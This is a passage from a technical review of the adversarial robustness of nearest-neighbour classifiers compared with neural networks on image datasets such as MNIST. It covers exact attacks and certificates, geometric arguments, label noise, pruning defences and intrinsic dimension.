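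At the smaller budget of 0.1, 1-NN still did much better than a standard network. Wang and colleagues found an exact robust accuracy of 72.9% for 1-NN, compared with at most 18.3% for a network with two convolutional layers. They could certify nothing for the network at this budget. Voráček and Hein later certified 78.3% for 1-NN, more than the earlier "exact" figure, probably mainly because they required the perturbed pixels to stay between 0 and 1, while the earlier calculation let them go outside that range. This gave an attacker considerable extra freedom on MNIST, where most pixels are already at one end of the range.

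### The region-based attack and more than one neighbour

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, generalised the idea beyond 1-NN. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and random forests all divide the input space into convex regions with flat sides, each with one label. Their region-based attack finds the closest point to the input in every region with a different label, then keeps the closest of these points. For 1-NN the regions are the Voronoi cells, so the attack solves the same problem as the primal-dual method, but without its screening steps.

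For k-NN, a region consists of all the points that share the same k nearest neighbours. With n training images there are up to "n choose k" regions, each with k(n − k) linear constraints. For 2,000 training images and k = 3, that is up to about 1.3 billion regions. Yang and colleagues therefore also proposed an approximate attack, which takes the 50 closest training images with a different label and searches only the regions that contain them. Any perturbation it finds fools the classifier, but a smaller one may exist in a region it did not search.

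They tested the exact and approximate attacks on telling 1s from 7s, after compressing the MNIST images to 25 numbers by principal component analysis. Against 1-NN, the exact attack needed a mean L-infinity perturbation of 0.070 and the approximate attack 0.073. A straight-line attack needed 0.161, a black-box attack that used only the classifier's output needed 0.251, and PGD on a smoothed substitute needed 0.262. The three usual attacks made 1-NN look two to four times as robust as it was. All these perturbations were measured on the compressed features, so their sizes can't be compared with those of pixel changes.

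In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) ran the region-based attack on full-size images of 3s and 5s, with 1,000 training images of each. They compared it with their own gradient attack, which picks a few nearby training images from the right class and from one wrong class, then moves the input until the wrong-class images are within the distance of the k-th neighbour and the right-class images are outside it. The attack updates the chosen images and that distance as the input moves. It also restarts from several nearby wrong-class images to avoid getting stuck.

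| k | Region-based attack: mean L2 size and time | Gradient attack: mean L2 size and time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.475 (exact), 30 hours | 2.748, 5 minutes |
| 3 | 2.986 (approximate), 11 hours | 2.967, 5 minutes |
| 5 | 3.247 (approximate), 44 hours | 3.091, 5 minutes |

At k = 1, the approximate region-based attack took two hours and found the same mean perturbation as the exact attack. At k = 3 and k = 5, the gradient attack found slightly smaller perturbations than the approximate attack and took less than 1% as long, so the approximate attack had missed closer regions. The exact mean of 2.475 is much larger than the 1.491 for all ten digits. This is at least partly because the two-digit classifier had only 1,000 wrong-class images instead of 54,000, so fewer wrong-class cells lie close to any input. Results on pairs of digits therefore make 1-NN look more robust than it is on the full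 task.

The perturbations in the table grow with k, which may mean that k-NN becomes more robust or only that the attacks get worse at finding the smallest perturbation. Wang and colleagues calculated lower and upper bounds on the mean smallest perturbation for telling 0s from 8s. The bounds were 2.268 and 2.494 at k = 1, and 2.183 and 3.786 at k = 9. Because the lower bound fell slightly while the upper bound rose by about half, these figures don't show whether extra neighbours help.

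*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) presents GeoAdEx, an algorithm that starts in the region containing the input and searches outwards through neighbouring regions until it reaches one with a different label. Because it explores these regions in order of distance, it can find the smallest perturbation without examining distant ones. The number of nearby regions still grows quickly with k, so for larger k the algorithm uses approximations and no longer guarantees that the perturbation it finds is the smallest. The experiments do not include MNIST digits. The closest case is two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, again compressed to 25 numbers.

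*Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (2026) cites a 2024 method by Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella for producing k-NN certificates. The method uses abstract interpretation, a technique that analyses a whole set of possible inputs at once.

### Does the lead over a standard network survive?

For 1-NN on full-size MNIST images, Voráček and Hein report an exact robust accuracy of 52.1% at an L2 budget of 1.5. The combined attacks of 2018 had given an estimate of 53%, so they had missed very few adversarial perturbations. The exact accuracy falls to 47.3% at 1.58 and 23.7% at 2. The true median adversarial distance therefore lies between 1.5 and 1.58, which agrees with the 1.5 measured in 2018.

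1-NN is still more robust than the standard network. At 1.5, no attack can push the accuracy of 1-NN below 52.1%, while the network kept 8% under an attack that a better one could only improve on, so the difference is at least 44 percentage points. The exact result also puts 1-NN at least 17 points ahead of the adversarially trained network of 2018, which kept at most 35% at this L2 budget but was trained against L-infinity perturbations. Some networks trained for L2 robustness do better than 1-NN. Voráček and Hein list one with a certified accuracy of 62.8% at 1.58.

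The advantage of 1-NN over standard networks is much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset. Wang and colleagues repeated their L-infinity comparison on all ten of its classes with the same budget of 0.1. The exact robust accuracy of 1-NN was 21.8%, and the network's accuracy under attack was 18.2%. On clean images, 1-NN had an accuracy of 76.5% and the network 90.6%.

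## The geometric argument for nearest neighbours and its test on MNIST

The exact calculations confirm that 1-NN withstands larger L2 perturbations on MNIST than a standard network, but they don't explain why. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) offered an explanation based on the shape of the data. They proved it for idealised data, then tested it on artificial examples and MNIST.

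### Directions off the surface

Most points in MNIST's 784-dimensional space look like static. Handwritten 3s take up very little of that space, because a 3 can vary in only a limited number of ways, such as its slant or the thickness of its stroke, and still be a 3. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the images of each class lie on a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The codimension is the number of dimensions of the space minus the number of dimensions of the manifold. A thin wire in a room has dimension 1 and codimension 2, since there are two independent directions perpendicular to it.

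Training images determine a network's labels on the surface but leave its boundary largely unconstrained in directions off the surface. The higher the codimension, the more of these directions an attacker can use. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST images are black in almost every training image, so if a network has a separate weight for each of them, training barely moves those weights from their random starting values. An attacker can exploit these weights by brightening the corners. For 1-NN, if a pixel is black in every training image, brightening it by t adds t² to every squared distance, so the same training image remains the closest.

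More generally, the Voronoi cells of densely sampled data are elongated away from the surface the data lie on. Suppose training examples lie 0.1 apart along a straight line. Each cell is a slice 0.1 thick along the line, but it extends outwards until it meets the cell of an example on another surface. A perturbed image that leaves its surface therefore tends to stay in a cell of the right class until it is about halfway to another class.

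### How many training examples each method needs

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell count a classifier as robust if it gives the right label at every point within a distance ε of a class surface, not only near the test images. The ideal boundary for this purpose is what they call the decision axis, the set of points equally far from the two closest class surfaces. Its reach, r, is the shortest distance from the decision axis to any class surface. If the class surfaces are two parallel sheets 2 units apart, the decision axis is the sheet midway between them and the reach is 1.

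They compare 1-NN with a simplified model of adversarial training, which guarantees the right label inside a ball of radius r around each training example and guarantees nothing outside the balls. Suppose that every point on a class surface has a training example of its own class within a distance δ. Then each method is robust up to ε under the following condition:

- 1-NN: δ ≤ 2(r − ε)
- Training on balls: δ ≤ r − ε

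1-NN thus tolerates gaps between training examples that are twice as large. The proof uses the triangle inequality. An attacked image is at most ε from its own class surface, so it is at most ε + δ from a training example of its own class. The class surfaces are at least 2r apart, so every training example of another class is at least 2r − ε from the image. 1-NN is therefore correct if ε + δ < 2r − ε, which gives the first condition. In the other model, the image must lie inside a ball, so ε + δ can be at most r.

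A factor of two in the spacing can mean an enormous difference in the number of examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell work this out for two flat, parallel sheets of dimension k that are 2 apart. By Pythagoras, an attacked image is at most √(ε² + δ²) from the nearest example of its class. 1-NN then allows a δ of up to 2√(1 − ε), and training on balls allows √(1 − ε²). Since the number of examples needed to cover a sheet grows as 1/δ to the power k, training on balls needs more examples by a factor of

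(2 / √(1 + ε))^k ≥ 2^(k/2)

With k = 20 and ε = 0.5, the permitted values of δ are 1.41 and 0.87, and the factor is about 18,000. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), states the bound more cautiously, as a rate of growth in k without constant factors.

They also prove that for a fixed number of examples, the balls cover a share of the region around the surface that shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows. In high codimension, most points within ε of a surface are almost ε away from it. A ball of radius ε centred on the surface has narrowed nearly to a point at that distance from it, so it contains very few of them.

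### Where MNIST departs from the assumptions

If the training images covered the class surfaces densely enough, 1-NN would make no mistakes on clean digits. But it gets about 3% of them wrong, so the conditions of the theorem fail for at least part of MNIST. This is unsurprising because the number of examples needed grows exponentially with k. For two flat squares with sides of length 20, the grid that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe needs 450 points at δ = 1. For ten-dimensional sheets of the same width, the same kind of grid needs about 10¹⁵ points per sheet. About a trillion points per sheet would be enough for 1-NN.

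The theorem also requires separate classes. The reach is a minimum over the whole dataset, so a single place where the 4s come close to the 9s makes it small for the whole dataset. If two classes touch, the theorem gives no guarantee, and overlapping classes need a different analysis. The theorem's guarantee is all-or-nothing, whereas the exact results for 1-NN on MNIST show that about half the digits are safe at an L2 budget of 1.5.

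The model of adversarial training is also pessimistic. The theorem assumes that the network classifies points outside the balls as badly as possible, while a real network extends its labels beyond the training examples in some fairly regular way. For example, a flat boundary midway between two parallel sheets is enough to separate them, and a network trained on the balls could easily learn one. The factor of 2^(k/2) therefore compares 1-NN with the worst network that fits the balls, and only experiments can show how close real networks come to that worst case.

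### Why the best boundary depends on the norm

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use two concentric spheres, each forming one class, to show that the decision axis can differ between L2 and L-infinity. Under L2, it is the sphere halfway between them. Under L-infinity, the points within a given distance of a centre form a cube instead of a ball. If a cube resting on the north pole of the inner sphere grows until its upper corners touch the outer sphere, its centre is equally far from both classes in L-infinity and so lies on that norm's decision axis. In d dimensions, the corners of a cube are √d times as far from its centre as its faces are, so they touch the outer sphere while the cube is still small.

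With radii of 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, the cube's centre is only 0.098 from the inner sphere, while the halfway sphere is 1 away. A classifier that learned the L-infinity decision axis perfectly would therefore fail under an L2 perturbation about a tenth as large as one that a classifier with the halfway sphere as its boundary can withstand.

Schott and colleagues wrote that the leading adversarially trained network "overfits" on L-infinity, because it did badly under L2 and L0. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell objected to the word, arguing that the network had learned the boundary it was trained to learn, and that a boundary suited to L-infinity can't be expected to suit L2. They added that Schott and colleagues' own models showed the same pattern, since ABS did well under L2 and badly under L-infinity, while its variant with rounding did the opposite.

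The spheres only partly support this objection, because they show that training for L-infinity can produce a boundary that is weak under L2, but not that it must. At its most exposed points, the halfway sphere withstands an L-infinity perturbation of 1/√784, or about 0.036, and no boundary between these two classes has a better worst case. The halfway sphere is therefore optimal in the worst case under both norms. The adversarially trained network may have met its training objective and still have lost L2 robustness that it could have kept.

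### Circles and planes

To test the role of codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell placed two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension. They trained a small network on 1,000 random points from each circle and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, the basic iterative method (BIM). As the codimension rose from 1 to 500, the network failed under ever smaller perturbations. A 1-NN classifier labelled nearly all the same perturbed points correctly, but the attacks had targeted the network, not 1-NN.

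They also measured the direction of the perturbations. In codimension 1, 88% were within 10 degrees of pointing straight off the circle, compared with about 11% for random directions, so the network's weakness did lie off the circle. In codimension 500, the figure was 93%, but this isn't evidence of the same weakness, because only one of the 501 dimensions at each point runs along the circle, and almost every random perturbation would also point nearly straight off it.

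A second dataset consisted of two flat squares, 2 apart, with 450 training points on a grid and test points in the middle of the grid's cells. A network trained adversarially with an L2 budget of 1 still had adversarial examples well within that budget, and they became easier to find as the codimension grew. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points made the network more robust, but still less robust than 1-NN, which made no mistakes with 450 points.

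These results show that a real network can fall short in the way the theory predicts, even where a flat boundary would be perfect. The perfect score of 1-NN is less informative. If both squares use the same grid, as the description implies, every training point has another directly opposite it, so the 1-NN boundary is exactly the flat boundary midway between the squares. Just two training points, one directly opposite the other, would have given the same score.

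### The test on MNIST

On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used BIM to compute L-infinity perturbations against a standard network and against the adversarially trained network from Madry's group, then tested 1-NN on the perturbed images. 1-NN was much more accurate than the standard network. It was about as accurate as the adversarially trained network for perturbations up to 0.3, the maximum used in that network's training, and far more accurate for larger ones. At 0.5, 1-NN classified 78% of the images correctly, while the adversarially trained network classified none correctly.

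For 1-NN, this was a transfer attack, and the 78% can't measure its robustness. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any MNIST image a uniform mid-grey. A classifier must give that grey image a single label, so no classifier's true robust accuracy can exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%. Direct attacks with a budget of 0.3 had already reduced 1-NN's accuracy to 22%.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also built an attack for nearest neighbours. It repeatedly finds the closest training images and moves the input away from those in its own class and towards the rest. This attack fooled 1-NN but not the adversarially trained network. They concluded that the two classifiers make different mistakes and that combining them might help. Each attack worked on the classifier it was designed for and largely failed on the other, so neither comparison shows which classifier is more robust.

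Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then compared the adversarial images. Those that fooled the network looked like the original digits with noise added, while those that fooled 1-NN had begun to look like the target digit. The network was 91% confident that one of the images that fooled 1-NN was still a 0, though they thought most people would call it an 8. They argued that a classifier can be as wrong to keep its label after a perturbation as to change it, and that 1-NN comes closer to the boundaries people draw between digits. They based this on four example images and their own judgement of them.

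### Perturbations that change what people see

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested part of this argument with human readers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for small changes to an image that make people see a different digit while a classifier keeps the old label. For each test image, their method slightly rotates, shifts and resizes training images of other digits, picks one that matches closely, and moves the test image as far towards it as the allowed perturbation size permits. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

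At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the method succeeded on 21 of 100 images, and one of the researchers, editing pixels by hand, succeeded on 26%. At 0.4, the method succeeded on 37% and the researcher on 88%. Changing about 25 pixels, with no limit on the size of each change, succeeded on 55%. The table below shows how often each classifier agreed with the new human label on the successfully changed images.

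| Classifier | About 25 pixels changed | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Network trained against L-infinity 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| ABS with rounding | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The standard network agreed with people most often in every column. The two classifiers with the highest L-infinity robustness never agreed with them at 0.3, though those figures come from only 21 images. A network with certified robustness also often disagreed with people. It is proven to keep the correct test label on at least 87% of digits under any L-infinity perturbation up to 0.4. On all 100 of the automatically changed images at that budget, it matched the original label 96% of the time but the human label only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but under it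 the original label counts as correct even after the digit has changed.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell were therefore right that a network can make a mistake by keeping its label when an image is perturbed. Tramèr and colleagues did not test 1-NN, though, so their results don't show whether it does better. In 2018, attacks of size 0.3 left 1-NN wrong on 78% of digits, while people changed their reading of only about a quarter at that size. Unless perturbations this large can change people's reading of many more digits than the researchers found, most of the perturbed images that fool 1-NN at 0.3 still show the original digit. The human ratings that Golan and colleagues collected are better evidence for nearest neighbours, since people usually sided with a soft nearest-neighbour classifier when it disagreed with a network.

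Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no simple distance is likely to solve the problem. Suppose that, under some distance, every image of a digit were closer to all other images of that digit than to any image of another digit. 1-NN would then classify perfectly with one stored example per class, so finding such a distance is as hard as classification itself. Euclidean distance clearly lacks this property on photographs. In one of their ImageNet examples, a perturbation with an L2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. A classifier whose output stays the same under every perturbation of that size would give both images the same label.

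### Later tests of the off-surface account

In 2019, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell turned their argument into a training method. It searches for damaging perturbations within each training image's Voronoi cell, which extends further where no other class is near, instead of within a ball around the image. On MNIST the resulting network kept 76.3% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.4, compared with 2.6% for the network from Madry's group, which was trained with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the two methods performed equally well when averaged over all budgets, with the new one less accurate on clean images but more robust to larger perturbations.

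The gain on MNIST may come more from the larger perturbations used in training than from the shape of the cells. Tramèr and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.4 kept 90% accuracy against perturbations of that size, though under a different attack. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell got worse results when they tried ordinary adversarial training at 0.4, and they tested their own network only with the fast gradient sign method and BIM. It is also doubtful whether a classifier should keep its label at 0.4, because hand edits of that size could make people read most digits differently.

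Newer theory supports a role for codimension. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove for two-layer networks that a larger gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space makes attacks off the surface easier without affecting accuracy on clean data. The cause is harder to isolate in experiments. The circles always had dimension 1, so each increase in codimension also increased the input dimension. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to input dimension itself and reports experimental evidence for this, and the results on the circles are consistent with both explanations.

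Surplus dimensions do not seem to fully explain why networks are vulnerable. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, cite experiments in which reducing the dimension of the data did not bring the expected improvement in robustness. They attribute this to gradient descent, which quickly fits the directions in which the data vary a lot but takes far longer to fit those in which they vary little. Training usually stops before it has placed the boundary well in the low-variance directions. When they trained on clean MNIST images for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) with a faster-converging method, accuracy under PGD at 0.3 rose to about 80%. On CIFAR-10, after 4,000 epochs of ordinary training, it reached about 60% at 8/255.

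Those figures need checking with stronger attacks. The CIFAR-10 result is higher than the 47% they cite for an adversarially trained network, which would be remarkable for a network trained without perturbed images. Such long training drives the error on clean images almost to zero, and gradients can then become too small for PGD to follow. This gradient masking could account for much of the apparent gain.

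In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how much of the space of images a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident of a given class, and estimated the number of directions in which the resulting images varied. The estimate for a standard CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower estimates, but even the best had about 250.

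This fits the idea that training leaves the space off the surface unconstrained, since a standard network confidently assigns the label "cat" to images that look like static to people. But the method itself produces part of the correlation. If a network is easy to fool, a tiny change to the starting noise is enough, and the resulting images vary in nearly every direction because the noise does. The size of the class regions also can't be the whole explanation, because the Voronoi cells of 1-NN fill the entire space too, and 1-NN is still more robust on MNIST than a standard network. The robustness of 1-NN depends on where the boundaries between those regions lie.

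Salvatore and colleagues also point out that off-surface directions can't fully explain adversarial examples, because David Stutz and colleagues had found some on the surface. Long Voronoi cells don't protect 1-NN against those. Along the surface, the cells are only as wide as the gaps between training images, and 1-NN depends on having neighbours of the right class close by.

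## When nearest neighbours are fragile

A mislabelled training image has its own Voronoi cell, even if it lies in the middle of its true class, and an attacker who can push an input into that cell fools 1-NN. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, proved that where labels are uncertain, such cells reduce the robustness of 1-NN to zero as the training set grows. The same holds for k-NN if k stays fixed.

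### One wrong label is enough

More training data can make 1-NN less robust when some labels are wrong. Suppose every point on a line one unit long belongs to class A, but each training example has a 1% chance of being labelled B. Among 1,000 evenly spaced examples, about ten have the wrong label, and an average input is about 0.05 from the nearest of them. Among 100,000 examples, about 1,000 have the wrong label, and the average distance falls to about 0.0005. The region misclassified around each mislabelled example is much smaller, but an attacker needs only one point inside it.

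The problem barely affects clean accuracy. The mislabelled cells cover about 1% of the line, however many training examples there are. If 1% of test labels are also wrong, 1-NN has a test accuracy of about 98%, when no classifier could exceed 99%.

Raising k to 3 only delays the failure. 3-NN outputs B wherever at least two of three consecutive examples have the wrong label. A set of 1,000 examples probably contains no such place, but a set of 100,000 contains about 20 and a set of ten million contains about 2,000.

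The proof extends this reasoning to any fixed k by taking many tiny, non-overlapping balls close to the input. With enough data, every ball contains at least k training examples. With enough balls, there is almost certainly one in which the k examples nearest the centre all have the wrong label. This argument requires both labels to have some probability near the input. Where one label is certain, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that, with enough data, k-NN is robust at inputs far enough from the other class, even for a fixed k.

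MNIST is closer to the second case, since people agree on most of its digits. The theorem also concerns the limit of infinite data, so it doesn't establish how much robustness 1-NN loses with 60,000 images. But it suggests that a few wrong or ambiguous labels can reduce 1-NN's robustness far more than its accuracy.

### How many neighbours would be enough

k-NN does become robust if k grows fast enough with the number of training examples n and the number of dimensions d. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove this for k of at least the order of √(d n log n). With that many neighbours, the vote is close to its expected value everywhere at once, so an attacker can't find an unlucky spot. k-NN then agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the more probable label, and is robust wherever that classifier is.

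For MNIST's 784 dimensions and 60,000 images, the formula gives a k of about 22,700, before multiplying by a constant the theorem doesn't specify. MNIST has only about 6,000 images of each digit, so most of those neighbours would have to show other digits. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call such values too high to use in practice and leave open whether k has to grow so fast.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, found a much lower threshold for a related goal. The goal is a classifier that agrees with the Bayes-optimal one wherever data occur and gives any other point the label of the closest place where they do. k-NN approaches this classifier if k grows faster than log n, but can fail otherwise. In their counterexample, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and input x has a positive label with probability x. The logarithm of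 60,000 is only about 11, so a far smaller k may be enough, but a growth rate can't determine the right k for a single dataset.

### Removing training examples

Instead of raising k, one can remove the training examples that cause the trouble. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri do this in four steps:

1. Take a vote among the nearest neighbours of each training example, and accept the result only if the majority is large. With 2,000 training examples and the settings in their experiments, about 157 neighbours vote and more than 95% must agree.
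2. Mark an example as reliable if the vote matches its own label and every training example within a distance r gets the same result.
3. Keep all reliable examples, and as many others as possible without leaving two examples of different classes within r of each other.
4. Run 1-NN on the remaining examples.

If an input is within τ of a reliable example, every remaining wrong-class example is more than r − τ away. The margin guarantee then gives a safe radius of at least r/2 − τ. The radius stated in the paper, r − 2τ, is twice as large, and the separation alone can't guarantee it. If two examples of different classes are just over r apart, the 1-NN boundary runs halfway between them, only about r/2 from each.

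They tested the method on 1s and 7s from MNIST, with 1,000 training and 500 test images of each digit. The other datasets were Halfmoon, two noisy crescents in the plane, and Abalone, whose task is to predict a shellfish's age group from seven measurements. One attack moved the input in a straight line towards the nearest example of another class. The others were a gradient attack on a smoothed 1-NN and transfer attacks from substitute classifiers.

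On Halfmoon and Abalone, the pruned classifier was more accurate than ordinary 1-NN at every perturbation size under the first two attacks. On the MNIST pair, it was slightly less accurate for small perturbations and more accurate for large ones. It still had some accuracy at an L2 perturbation size of 3, but the researchers judged that the attacked 1s had by then become ambiguous even to people.

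Pruning also reduced clean accuracy on the MNIST pair. A network trained to imitate the pruned classifier classified 94.8% of the test images correctly and agreed with the pruned classifier on 98.7%, so the pruned classifier's accuracy was at most about 96%. By the same calculation, ordinary 1-NN's accuracy was at least 98%.

None of these attacks finds the smallest perturbation, so the benefit could have been smaller than it appeared. Yang and colleagues later tested the method with their region-based attack, which does find the smallest perturbation for 1-NN. On images of 1s and 7s, each compressed to 25 numbers, the method increased the mean smallest L-infinity perturbation by only 6%.

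Their own defence, adversarial pruning, has a simpler rule. It keeps the largest set of training examples in which any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds this set efficiently. For three or more, finding the largest set is NP-hard, but an approximate solution still separates the classes.

The Bayes-optimal classifier can be fragile. If two classes alternate in stripes narrower than the perturbation, it is perfect on clean inputs but wrong on every attacked one, while a classifier that always gives the same label is right half the time under any attack. Yang and colleagues therefore define the ideal as the classifier with the highest robust accuracy at radius r, and use pruning to approximate it from a finite sample.

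The table shows their results for 1-NN on the same compressed 1s and 7s. They measured clean accuracy on 200 test images and perturbations on 100 correctly classified images.

| Required distance between classes (2r) | Training images kept | Clean accuracy | Mean smallest L-infinity perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,007 | 97.5% | 0.070 |
| 0.2 | 13,004 | 97.5% | 0.072 |
| 0.6 | 11,128 | 96.5% | 0.097 |
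| 1.0 | 6,783 | 81.0% | 0.118 |

At a required distance of 0.6, pruning removed about one training image in seven, increased the mean smallest perturbation by 39% and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. At 1.0, it kept only 41 more images than keeping every 1 and discarding every 7 would have. The benefit was larger where classes overlap more. For T-shirts and shirts from Fashion-MNIST, a required distance of 0.6 removed 39% of the training images and raised the mean smallest perturbation from 0.029 to 0.075.

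Adversarial training, by contrast, did not help 1-NN. When Yang and colleagues added perturbed copies of the training images to the stored set, the mean smallest perturbation needed to change the prediction for 1s and 7s fell by 12%.

### How far apart the classes are

If overlapping classes were the main weakness of 1-NN, it should do well on datasets without overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the closest training image of another class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a selection of ImageNet classes. The table gives the smallest distances.

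| Dataset | Between a test and a training image | Between two training images | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure for training images leaves out three of 73,257 examples because they were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases.

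In all four datasets, images of different classes are more than twice the usual budget apart, so perturbations within that budget can't make them identical. A perfectly robust classifier for these images therefore exists in principle. Its boundary is the decision axis from the geometric argument, which is more than the budget away from every image.

Half of MNIST's separation of 0.737 is about 0.37, so the separation allows perfect robust accuracy on the training images at the common budget of 0.3 but not at 0.4. Some datasets are less well separated. Of the 13 datasets in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021), most have few features, and five contained nearly identical examples with different labels.

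Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, proved that 1-NN approaches perfect robust accuracy on separated classes as the training set grows. The proof requires 1-NN to use the same distance measure that limits the attacker. As in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on densely sampled data, the result holds because nearly every input eventually has a training example of its own class very close to it.

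Some methods that classify by nearby examples can be fragile even when the classes are well separated. A histogram classifier divides the space into boxes and labels each by majority vote. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example with one class between 0 and 0.25 and the other between 0.5 and 1. The box from 0.25 to 0.5 stays empty however much data arrives, so the classifier gives it a default label. If that label is the second class, an attacker can cause an error by pushing an input from the first class past 0.25. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, robust accuracy stays at 80%, although the gap between the classes is 0.25.

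In their experiment on noiseless Halfmoon data, the robust accuracy of 1-NN rose towards 100% as the training set grew, while the histogram classifier's fell to about 50%. They also proved that 1-NN after adversarial pruning approaches the highest possible robust accuracy even when the classes overlap. On noisy Halfmoon data, its robust accuracy levelled off at about 80%.

### Why separation is not enough

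Halfmoon has only two dimensions, so a few thousand examples cover it densely. MNIST images are much farther from their neighbours. Suppose the classes are 10 apart in L2, the nearest right-class example is 9 from the input, and the nearest wrong-class example is 10 away. An ideal classifier could withstand any perturbation shorter than 5, but the margin guarantee for 1-NN is only (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5. If the two examples lie in perpendicular directions from the input, the boundary between them is about 0.71 from the input.

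On 1s and 7s, 1-NN was also less robust than the separation between the classes permits. Pruning just three of the 13,007 images left the classes at least 0.2 apart. An ideal classifier could then withstand perturbations of almost 0.1 on nearly every image, but the smallest perturbation that changed 1-NN's prediction averaged 0.072. The training images were too sparse for 1-NN to benefit fully from the separation.

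L-infinity distances also make MNIST look better separated than it is for 1-NN. Most pixels are black or white, so a single differing pixel can put two images almost 1 apart. Two handwritten 3s usually differ by nearly 1 at some pixel too, so a large distance between classes doesn't imply that images within a class are close together. The 1-NN classifiers in the earlier MNIST experiments used Euclidean distance, and the L-infinity measurements give no useful margin for it.

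Networks also have trouble with finite data. When Yang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using ten-step PGD with a budget of 0.031, it kept about 93% accuracy on training images but only 43.5% on test images. Because the classes in CIFAR-10 are separated, a better classifier exists for these images, but neither storing examples nor adversarial training is sure to find it.

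Their MNIST results also make it less certain that 1-NN is more robust than standard networks at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Two standard networks kept 59.8% and 86.0% accuracy under the same kind of attack. At this budget, Voráček and Hein certified 78.3% for 1-NN, while the small network that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested kept at most 18.3%. A stronger attack could lower the first two figures, but 1-NN's lead evidently depends on which network it is compared with.

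### Intrinsic dimension and natural images

In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the number of training examples 1-NN needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. For real images, researchers estimate a local intrinsic dimension, ℓ, which describes how fast the number of examples grows with distance from an input. If doubling the distance brings in four times as many examples, ℓ is 2, however many pixels the images have. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) proves that 1-NN becomes easier to fool as ℓ rises, because it takes less noise, on average, to turn a more distant neighbour into the nearest one. *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to the whole ranking of neighbours.

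The formula follows from the definition. If the number of examples within a distance t grows as t^ℓ, the first neighbour is typically (1/m)^(1/ℓ) times as far away as the m-th. To bring the m-th neighbour as close as the first, an attacker must therefore close a share of its distance equal to about

1 − (1/m)^(1/ℓ)

For the 100th neighbour, this is 60% of the distance at ℓ = 5 but only 14% at ℓ = 30. Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, showed that the formula gives a typical value. The 2020 theorem had stated that the attack always succeeds just above that value.

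A change in the ranking fools 1-NN only if the new nearest neighbour has the wrong label. Suppose the closest wrong-class example is the 20th neighbour. At ℓ = 5, the nearest right-class example is typically 55% as far away as the wrong-class one, and the margin guarantee is 23% of the distance to the wrong-class one. At ℓ = 30, these figures are typically 90% and 5%.

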